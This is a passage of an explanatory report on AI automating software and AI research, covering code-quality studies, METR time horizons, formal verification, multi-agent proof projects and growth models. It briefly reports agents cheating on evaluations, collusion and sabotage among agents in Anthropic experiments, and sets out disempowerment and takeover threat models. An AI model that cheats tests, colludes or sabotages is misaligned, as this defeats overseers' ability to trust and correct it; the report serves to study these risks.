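Larsen and Moghaddam got a more favourable result when they studied the structure of 74 Java projects, most of which used Anthropic's Claude Code. These projects grew by 13 per cent relative to similar ones, while the number of architectural smells barely changed.

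| Study | Output or size | Warnings | Cognitive complexity | Architectural smells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | +29% lines added | +30% | +42% | not measured |
| *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* | large early gains, only without earlier AI tools | +18% | +39% | not measured |
| Larsen and Moghaddam | +13% total code | not measured | not measured | +1% (not significant) |

The results are compatible, because agents could write convoluted functions without tangling the connections between packages. But the Java study followed projects for only six months after adoption, and structural faults might take longer to build up. The number of smells per thousand lines fell by 7 per cent because the amount of code grew while the number of smells stayed about the same.

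Teams can probably affect how much quality declines. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) links written instructions for AI agents, stored with a project's code, to a smaller decline. Such instructions are not enough by themselves, since the Cursor projects had them too.

All this evidence lags behind the technology. The projects in the Cursor study had adopted the tool by March 2025, when AI models could only finish much shorter tasks than they can now.

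### Autonomy measured by task length

METR measures AI models' ability to work alone by their time horizon. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model has an even chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
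2. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and a program usually checks the result.
3. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths, and reads off where it crosses 50 per cent.

The curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the time horizon and β controls how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent has a 50 per cent chance of completing a two-hour task, 80 per cent for a half-hour task and 20 per cent for an eight-hour one.

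| Model | Period | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | 4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | early 2025 | 1.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | early 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | autumn 2026 | about one working week |

In mid-2026, Anthropic put the doubling time of AI agents' task horizon at about four months, down from an earlier figure of seven months. In November, Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements with longer, more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, puts the latest doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon grows tenfold in a year.

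A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. Half of the attempts at that length fail, so it would not be safe to leave the work unchecked. At 80 per cent reliability, the horizon of Opus 4.6 was only about an hour.

The tasks also have clearer instructions and tests of success than most jobs. The people who set the times were new to the problem, like freelancers rather than experienced team members. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the quality of the whole result.

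### How much to trust the time horizon

The figures are very uncertain. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that leaving out publicly available tasks cut the model's horizon from 12 hours to about 7. Until the November update, very few tasks were long enough to test the best models. Only 5 of 228 took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

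How evaluators count cheating can matter even more. Metavert reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. A large systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

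Doublings of the time horizon may still not be equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with each doubling. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid rise after Opus 3 may have been easy for this reason, but the growth since early 2025 has all been above 30 minutes.

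Models are also weaker at tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI ability in METR's November update, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Their ability to carry out tasks autonomously has grown far faster than their ability to decide which tasks are worth doing.

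### How often people step in

Anthropic has data on real work, where instructions are often vague. It reports that in May 2026 Claude succeeded in 76 per cent of coding sessions on the company's most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, up from about 26 per cent six months earlier. It also reports that the rate at which staff correct Claude, redirect it or take over has fallen steadily for a year, including on the hardest tasks, but it gives no figures.

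Another copy of Claude judged the sessions and counted each as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. This measure could miss errors that nobody had noticed yet. Staff may also step in less because they trust Claude more or are supervising several agents at once. A fall in corrections shows that Claude is working more autonomously, but is weaker evidence that its work has improved.

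Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. They considered whether the code worked and whether other engineers could understand it and build on it. Their view suggests that the added complexity in the open-source studies might be a temporary weakness of early agents, but Anthropic has not published complexity measurements that would confirm this.

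### Review becomes the bottleneck

Even if AI code is as good as human code, people have to review much more of it. Review limits software development much as manufacturing time limits chip design. If review takes up a fifth of the work on each change, an agent that writes code instantly can make the whole process at most five times as fast. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after a similar limit in computing.

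Anthropic has already run into this limit. Its engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024, so they must be reading faster, spending more of their time on review, or reading less of each change. Code output is growing elsewhere too. Anthropic reports that developers saved about a billion sets of changes on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, in all of 2025, and were saving 275 million a week by mid-2026.

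The obvious response is to have AI review the code. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer based on Claude now reads every proposed change before it can enter the main codebase. In the company's tests on old code, it caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. These bugs had escaped the company's earlier checks, so catching a third is a useful gain. But the reviewer would still have missed the rest, and the figure doesn't account for the false alarms engineers would have had to deal with.

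When the same family of models, such as Claude, both writes and reviews code, a misunderstanding that causes a bug could also lead the reviewer to approve it. A human reviewer might make different mistakes. Using another company's model as the reviewer would reduce this risk, though models trained on similar data may still make some of the same mistakes.

Automated review could also create a feedback loop between complexity and autonomy. If code is too long or convoluted for people to check, they have more reason to leave the checking to AI. Once few people read the code, developers have less reason to keep it readable. He et al. make the related point that readability stays important unless AI development no longer needs human review. None of the open-source studies tested whether this loop exists, and developers may still want readable code because tangled code is also harder for agents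 to change.

### Using AI to repair and prove code

Lehman's second law allows for work that keeps complexity down, and agents have made some of that work much faster. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the fixes would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have assigned an engineer to them for that long, so without AI the faults would probably have stayed. The fixes made the software more reliable, though not necessarily simpler.

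Formal verification can make complex code trustworthy without anyone having to read it all. A test shows that a program works on particular inputs, while a formal proof shows that it has some property on every input of a given kind. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step of the proof. The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that this suits language models well, because it doesn't matter if they make things up. The checker rejects a wrong proof, and the model tries again.

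Until recently, such proofs took experts years to write. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. According to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project automatically turned these tests into precise statements, and Claude then proved that no input up to 64 megabytes could cause a crash. Along the way, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

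*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total length of the proofs in its title, and OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. Measured by number of parts, Claude made these projects much more complex. But a person who wants to know whether a library can crash now has less to check, because the proof checker verifies the proof. The person only needs to trust the checker and understand the statement it confirmed.

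That statement is narrower than "this software is safe". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantees cover 239 specified ways into the libraries when they run in a mathematical model of one type of processor and Linux. A program can satisfy these guarantees and still give wrong answers. Claude also proved a stronger property for the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression program, by showing that it follows the published standard. Most software has no such standard, so someone would first have to write down exactly what it should do.

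Continuing change is also a problem for proofs, because each one applies to a particular version of the compiled code. Claude may have to repair the proof or write a new one after each update. If this continues to take little effort, developers could keep changing their programs without losing the guarantee, and reviewers could spend their time judging whether the program should do what it does.

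## Coordination among AI agents, firms and governments

Agents proving that different software libraries won't crash can work without waiting for one another. In most large projects, though, the parts depend on one another, so the people or agents working on them have to agree on who does what and pass on their results.

Good coordination can strengthen a feedback loop by letting more contributors work at once and build on each other's finished work instead of repeating it. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that these gains can speed up progress even when each advance takes more effort than the last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement can operate through an arrangement of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, not only inside one machine.

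### Why large groups slow down

Coordination also takes time. A group of n workers contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten workers form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950, which is 110 times as many. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360, used this formula in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to help explain why adding programmers to a late project tends to make it later.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each worker has to spend 1 per cent of their time keeping up with each colleague:

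| Workers | Pairs | Time each has left for work | Total work done (in full-time workers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 91% | 9.1 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 51% | 25.5 |
| 80 | 3,160 | 21% | 16.8 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 1% | 1.0 |

Beyond about 50 workers, each new worker takes up more of the others' time than they contribute. Groups avoid this by reducing the number of pairs that need to talk. If everyone reports to one manager, a group of 100 needs only 99 such pairs, but the manager has no time for anything else. A shared record, such as a plan or a library of finished work, can work better, because each worker writes a result down once and the others look it up only when they need it.

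AI agents can read a colleague's notes in seconds, so each communication link takes them less time than it takes people. But while a single agent keeps all its work in one running record, agents in a team have to condense what they know into messages, which inevitably leave things out.

### When several agents beat one

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured this trade-off at Google. They tried 260 combinations of task, AI model and team structure, comparing a single agent with four kinds of team:

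- Independent agents worked separately, and their answers were simply joined together.
- Centralised teams had a lead agent that divided up the work and checked the results.
- Decentralised teams discussed the task as equals.
- Hybrid teams had a lead agent but also let members talk to one another.

The teams and the single agents had the same tools, instructions and total budget, so each team member could take fewer steps than an agent working alone.

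| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing real software bugs | above 45% for most models | −2% | −15% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

In financial analysis, where agents can search different sources at the same time, centralised teams raised the success rate from 35 to 63 per cent. Making an object in Minecraft, by contrast, takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did any useful work.

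Teams tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent's success rate passed about 45 per cent, because there was less left to gain and coordination took as much effort as before. But decentralised teams did slightly better on office tasks, even though the single agent already succeeded 63 per cent of the time. The statistical model behind the threshold explained only 37 per cent of the variation in results, and each software result is based on just 20 problems.

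Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17-fold and centralised teams only about fourfold. These figures estimate the extra computing that coordination failures caused. The share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. Both measures favoured teams whose work was checked.

Teams of agents may still be useful, even though newer models pass the 45 per cent mark on many more tasks than the study's 2025 models did. The experiments fixed the budget, so they could only test whether to divide a given amount of work. A company might spend ten times as much on computing to finish a project in a fifth of the time, or to attempt one that a single agent could never finish. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents, at a cost of about $20,000, wrote a 100,000-line compiler (a program that turns code into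 machine instructions) that could compile the Linux kernel.

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* warns that developers often use teams of agents where one would do better. Some spent months on elaborate designs before discovering what a single agent could do with better instructions. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, sending a request and getting a result back. They have trouble when they must deal with one another as equals who have their own goals and no clear hierarchy. The company's experiments produced collusion and sabotage as well as ordinary confusion. Von Neumann had the same worry about machines whose parts are too independent.

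### Two very large proofs

Mathematics suits teams of agents unusually well. A proof breaks down into smaller statements, and a proof checker can confirm each one, so agents can safely use one another's results. Two projects published in autumn 2026 tested this at a much larger scale than earlier work.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which was 129 pages long, in 1995. Rewriting it so that a computer could check every step looked likely to take many years. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a human project with five years of funding whose leader said he could not do it alone.

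Dozens of Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in August 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The solution was Prove2Me, a platform built around a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on, so agents could see which unproved pieces were ready to work on. The platform also described each theorem in plain language, so agents could find and reuse earlier results.

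People occasionally told the agents what to prioritise, such as finishing one particular theorem soon. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, these people wrote no mathematics or code beyond a one-line statement of the goal. The agents usually checked one another's statements before trying to prove them, which caught several false ones early. On the third day, for instance, one agent pointed out an error in another's planned argument, and the second agent checked the point and dropped the plan.

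In November Anthropic published a rerun with 1,000 agents, including one lead, and no human steering. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how the agents used an ordinary shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. A thousand agents have 499,500 possible pairs, so they could hardly have coordinated by messaging one another individually. When Anthropic put 100 agents on one machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs, so it gave each agent its own machine in the final version.

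The other, larger project dealt with the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Roughly 100 authors had proved it over decades, in about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of the proof. They found 34 noteworthy places where the published argument needed repair or a different approach, along with many minor slips.

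| | Fermat, August | Fermat, rerun | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 | dozens |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 24 days |
| Lines of code | 13 million | about 1.9 million | 43.1 million |
| Human direction | occasional instructions on priorities | none during the run | throughout |
| Material supplied | existing human-made libraries | 60 statements to prove, 47 proved lemmas and a one-sentence sketch | an initial blueprint |

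The Fermat rerun was about nine times as fast as the original, but the larger team explains only part of this. The rerun's 1,000 agents together wrote tokens, the small pieces of text that models produce, only about three times as fast as the dozens in the original run. The other factor of three came from needing a third as many tokens. The rerun also used a newer model, and its agents started with the 47 lemmas from the first proof. Martin calls it a toy experiment, and showing how much the extra agents helped would take further runs with the same model and materials.

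*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors to Axiom's project, so people did more than the phrase "swarms of agents" might suggest. That is far fewer than the hundred or so mathematicians who wrote the original proof, though those mathematicians also had to discover it.

Both projects produced results that later projects can use. In November, Axiom released *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, a 16-million-line library of algebraic geometry that people and agents can import into new proofs. This is Arthur's loop, in which finished work becomes a component of later work, and it runs faster because nobody needs to recheck the components. However, Anthropic says its first Fermat proof is not yet in a form that Mathlib, the main community library, would accept. Even a proof that is certain to be correct adds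 little to the loop if it is hard to find or reuse.

### Improvements that spread between companies

AI companies share results too, often without meaning to. They read one another's papers, use the same software and hire one another's staff. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models what happens when improvements spread this way.

For a single company, the model calculates a reproduction number, similar to the number of people infected by one person with an infectious disease. It is how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research, after allowing for gains lost on the way into the next AI model, divided by how much harder further progress becomes. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one, and if it is below 1, the effects of an improvement die away. Ignoring delays, this threshold is the same as a growth exponent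 p of 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.6, and that each improvement at one also produces 0.5 of an improvement at the other. Company A then makes an improvement of size 1.

| Round | A with no sharing | A with sharing | B with sharing | Total with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.21 |
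| 3 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

If each unit of improvement at a company leads to only 0.6 units there in the next round, the improvement soon fades. If two such companies share improvements, so that each unit at one also leads to 0.5 units at the other, their total grows by 10 per cent a round, because 0.6 + 0.5 is 1.1. When companies differ in strength, the total eventually grows each round by a factor equal to the spectral radius of the matrix of these numbers. The links can be weak if there are enough of them. With ten companies at 0.6, each needs to pass on only about 0.045 to each of the others for the total to stop shrinking. A larger group has more pairs of companies, which makes it harder to manage but also gives improvements more routes to spread.

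Burtsev also simulates three ways of organising the industry. Each simulation records when the first company or bloc reaches human-level AI, meaning broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, and when it reaches a much higher, superhuman level.

| Scenario | Research effort | Delay before an improvement feeds back | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
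| Closed laboratories, little sharing | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open network, much sharing | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Rival blocs, some sharing | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 | 4.5 |

The rival blocs reach human-level AI first because they put in the most effort. The open network puts in the least effort but moves fastest from human-level to superhuman AI. In the model, more effort speeds up research without changing the reproduction number, while more sharing raises the network's number directly. The delay before improvements return in new models also limits how fast they can compound, however much research companies do.

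Burtsev chose the numbers to show how the mechanisms differ, not to make forecasts, and nobody has yet measured how much one company's improvements help another. The model assumes that one company's progress never slows the others. In reality, a successful company may outbid its rivals for chips and researchers, and using other people's results takes work. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* applies a similar idea to the whole economy, with research in one sector raising the productivity of research in others.

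### Hanson and Yudkowsky on where growth happens

The model bears on a debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky held on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. Both thought machine intelligence could bring enormous change, but they disagreed mainly over whether one system could improve far enough beyond the rest of the world to take control.

Hanson thought it unlikely that one company could outgrow the rest of the economy, because innovation usually spreads. Firms buy most of their tools and parts from others, and each benefits from thousands of improvements made elsewhere. He imagined UberTool, a company that makes tools for its own use, keeps them secret and uses them to make better tools. He doubted that investors should believe its plan to outgrow the economy. Engelbart's laboratory had come close to trying such a plan. Its software was years ahead of its time, but the laboratory did not take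 over the computer industry. Hanson expected AI projects that traded with others to beat those that tried to do everything themselves.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak to count, because better software didn't change the researchers' brains. He also doubted that AI systems with different designs could trade their abilities as firms trade parts. People can't swap pieces of their brains, and a skill learned by one design might be useless to another. An AI that could rewrite itself would have little need to trade, because it could make improvements faster than it could find them elsewhere.

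So far, Hanson's picture fits the industry of 2026 better than Yudkowsky's. Several companies build frontier models, and methods spread between them. If nostalgebraist is right, reasoning training reached Anthropic about a year after OpenAI, which would make it a slow example of such a transfer. Companies also try to prevent transfers, as Anthropic did when it removed details from METR's report. But Yudkowsky was describing a system that could do its own research with little help, and no company has one yet.

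In Burtsev's model, where growth happens is separate from how fast it happens. Hanson's case against one system taking over does not rule out an intelligence explosion, because an explosion could happen across the whole industry. Hanson never claimed otherwise, and in 2008 he wrote that if past changes in growth were any guide, machine intelligence might make the world economy double in weeks rather than years.

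### How competition could hand control to machines

If growth is spread among many firms, no single system is in charge, but people may not be either. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, illustrated this with a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In the story, companies begin using software that helps managers make decisions. It works so well that they let it manage staff directly, and eventually it replaces most managers, including some chief executives. Companies that hold back lose business to those that adopt it.

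The automated companies then trade increasingly with one another, since they can negotiate and deliver faster than companies that wait for people. Together they mine materials, generate power and build machines, until they need nothing from outside the group. Critch called this a "production web". People can no longer follow what it does or easily shut it down, and it eventually uses up resources people need to survive. No company planned this, and replacing any one of them would not help, because a competitor would take over its role.

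In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues extended the argument from companies to governments and culture. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests reasonably well, though far from perfectly.
2. They do so partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to work, pay taxes, fight and create.
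3. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in most of these roles.
4. Competition will push firms and governments to make the substitution, even if many people would rather they didn't.
5. As these systems need people less, they will have less reason to serve them, and people will find it harder to influence them.
6. Losses in one system will spread to the others. For example, companies that depend little on human workers could use their wealth to change laws and public opinion.
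7. People could therefore lose their influence permanently, without any AI seizing power.

The second premise has some historical support. Governments funded by oil revenue rather than taxes have often been less responsive to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues use such states as an example. Norway is an exception, but it was a well-established democracy before it found oil. The fourth premise fits Turchin and colleagues' evidence on how military pressure from neighbours shaped premodern states.

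Anthropic expects something like the production web to emerge in some areas. It writes that institutions where agents are faster or cheaper will become "agent-only". Anthropic's own research is not yet agent-only, because people still supervise the work that Claude leads.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Critch that AI systems that did what their owners wanted would warn them of the danger and help them avoid it. On this view, the production web scenario mostly describes AI that fails to serve its owners. This is partly right, because good advice would make it much harder for people to approach disaster without noticing. But a manager who knows that automation is bad for everyone still loses business if only their firm refuses to automate, so advice solves the problem only if it also helps rivals make and keep agreements.

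Another reply is that people who own shares in automated companies might stay rich and influential, since pensioners and landlords already live on assets without working. This would not help people with few assets, and property rights depend on courts and governments, which the argument says would become less responsive. Ownership may therefore slow the process more than prevent it.

The fourth premise relies on a somewhat mechanical reading of history, because governments have often stopped competition from deciding everything. They banned child labour, for instance, even though factories that used it could undercut those that did not. Such rules work when they cover all the serious competitors. A government can usually arrange that within one country, but AI companies compete across borders.

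### Stopping together and stopping alone

An agreement to pause would be the most direct way to slow AI development through coordination. In June 2026 Anthropic said that it would expect to slow down or temporarily stop frontier development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Its conditions are demanding because several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same terms and be able to check on one another. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

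Compliance with an agreement would be hard to check because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and chips and data centres have many other uses. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify an agreement, but notes that such arrangements took decades to build.

Verification may not be enough, depending on what the companies want. If each would rather pause with the others than race, and fears only being the one that stops while the rest continue, reliable checks would remove the reason to race. But if a company would most like to race while its rivals pause, the agreement also needs a penalty for cheating. Anthropic says the incentive to defect would be "enormous", because whoever carried on could inherit the lead, so an agreement would probably need both verification and penalties.

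Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reports doubts about Anthropic's motives. The warning came days after Anthropic filed confidential papers for a share sale, and critics have accused it of using safety to slow its rivals. In February it had also dropped a promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone while competitors continued would not help anyone.

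That change is consistent with the June statement, though it is also convenient for Anthropic. The company argues that a pause by one laboratory would change who leads but would not bring about the wider discussion the world needs. A laboratory that paused would also lose customers and probably researchers, some of whom would go to its competitors.

Burtsev's model suggests that the effect could sometimes be larger. Suppose three companies each have a reproduction number of 0.6 and gain another 0.25 from each of the other two, for a total of 1.1. If one stops work and shares nothing, each remaining company's total falls to 0.85, below the threshold of 1, and their improvements no longer compound. If there are instead ten companies, each starting at 0.6 and gaining 0.055 from every other, losing one lowers each total only from about 1.1 to 1.04. A company whose own number is already above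 1 can continue its loop whatever the others do. Even below the threshold, ordinary research would go on, so a lone pause would at best slow progress.

In September 2026 a group of prominent researchers asked governments to prepare ways to slow AI before they are needed. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that the chief scientist of OpenAI, the chief scientific officer of Microsoft, a co-founder of Anthropic and Geoffrey Hinton helped write the group's white paper. The group estimates that once AI can do research as well as human experts, one developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. They also say an intelligence explosion is far from certain, since limited computing power, diminishing returns, long training runs or difficulty automating the work could prevent it.

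The paper proposes that governments be able to see how far companies have automated their research, and have ways to pause or slow it. Its proposals include mandatory incident reporting, independent evaluators and safety requirements for testing powerful systems. Reporting and evaluation would be useful even if no country agreed to a pause, and a government can require them of its own companies without waiting for others. Governments would need to start early, though, because in one of the paper's scenarios a year's worth of progress takes a few weeks, less time than most legislatures need to pass a law.

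## Growth models: can the AI research loop sustain itself?

A year's progress could shrink to a few weeks only if AI research kept accelerating once AI systems did most of the work. The usual way to test this starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, when people did all the research:

dA/dt = δ × L^m × A^(1−b)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent m is normally below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If m is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 0.3, each doubling of A cuts its percentage growth rate by about 19 per cent unless more researchers join.

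With a fixed number of researchers, the growth exponent p is 1 − b, so growth slows whenever b is above zero. Jones thought technology had still grown exponentially because it allowed the population to grow, which supplied more researchers.

AI could supply them much faster. Ord describes the step that many recent models take. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If C is the computing power that runs them, then L = C × A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

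dA/dt = δ × C^m × A^(1+m−b)

If C is fixed, p is now 1 + m − b. Two invented cases show how much depends on b:

| Who does the research | m | b | p | Each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 years |
| AI | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 15% longer | 20 years |
| A fixed human staff | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 23% longer | 30 years |
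| A fixed human staff | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 62% longer | about 200 years |

AI labour helps a great deal in both cases, but growth accelerates only when b is 0.3. In general, p is above 1 exactly when m/b is above 1. This ratio is r, the returns to research, which is how many times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles.

For A to keep growing at a steady rate, L has to rise by a factor of 2^(b/m) each time A doubles. Doubling A also doubles the AI workforce. In the first case L only has to rise about 1.5-fold, so growth speeds up. In the second case it would have to rise 2.6-fold, so growth slows down.

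The model assumes that AI can already do everything a human researcher does. It adds labour by running more copies of an AI, without making any copy more intelligent. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

### How much progress research buys

If progress has been fairly steady, r is the growth rate of AI training efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have been tripling each year, so r is 1, exactly at the threshold.

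Other cited estimates of efficiency growth run from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold, for the whole process of building a model. If research effort still triples, r could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.1. This range is hard to narrow because companies have released little data on how much computing power they have used to train models since 2024 or how they divide their research budgets.

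Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, is fairly optimistic about the size of r. Its *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns, and its *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* says software progress would more likely than not accelerate after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues cite the 2025 report for the finding that past software progress could not have accelerated without additional feedback loops. That finding is consistent with Forethought's optimism because p can be below 1 when people do the research and above 1 when AI does it.

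An r above 1 would not last for ever, because algorithms must eventually approach some limit. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the Forethought researcher Tom Davidson estimated in March 2025 that automation would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one, and possibly as many as ten years into one. At the recent pace, three years of efficiency gains would allow the chips that run 10 million AI workers to run about 270 million, and each worker would also be more capable. The article also reports that AI experts gave the argument for an intelligence explosion a 40 to 60 per cent chance of being broadly correct.

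### Scarce chips for experiments

AI systems that do research need chips to test their ideas as well as chips to run on. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about a tenth of its research computing for final training runs of released models, and the rest for experiments and other training.

How far this restricts the loop depends on how well extra labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. Suppose that labour and experiments matter equally at first, and AI then multiplies the labour while computing power for experiments stays fixed:

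| Increase in labour | Research effort if labour replaces experiments poorly (elasticity 0.5) | Moderately (1) | Well (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100-fold | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0 times | 32 times | 270 times |

If labour is a poor substitute for experiments, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could at most double the research effort. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity of substitution from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power. Both also co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which describes their findings as inconclusive.

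Nobody knows whether experiments must grow along with the models. If researchers can test ideas on small models, better algorithms will reduce the computing power each test needs, so a fixed number of chips can run more tests. If ideas have to be tested at nearly full size, each experiment will need more and more chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies find out by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

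Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that Anthropic's roughly doubled pace of progress already rules out the strictest bottlenecks. He accepts that milder ones, which he considers the most plausible kind, could still appear later. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic's chip supply had stayed fixed while its pace increased.

Progress may also depend on the size of the final training run. In one analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite, algorithms for basic training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. If the best new algorithms help only very large models, a company that stopped adding chips would eventually stop benefiting from better algorithms. But companies may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more chips each year. With a fixed supply, they could look for methods that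 get more out of small training runs, as university researchers already do.

### A condition with three measurable links

Cunningham and colleagues analyse a loop in which AI capability is a separate link between algorithmic efficiency and research effort. Research effort combines people, AI and experiments. Let v be the percentage rise in capability from a one per cent gain in efficiency, and u the percentage rise in research effort from a one per cent gain in capability.

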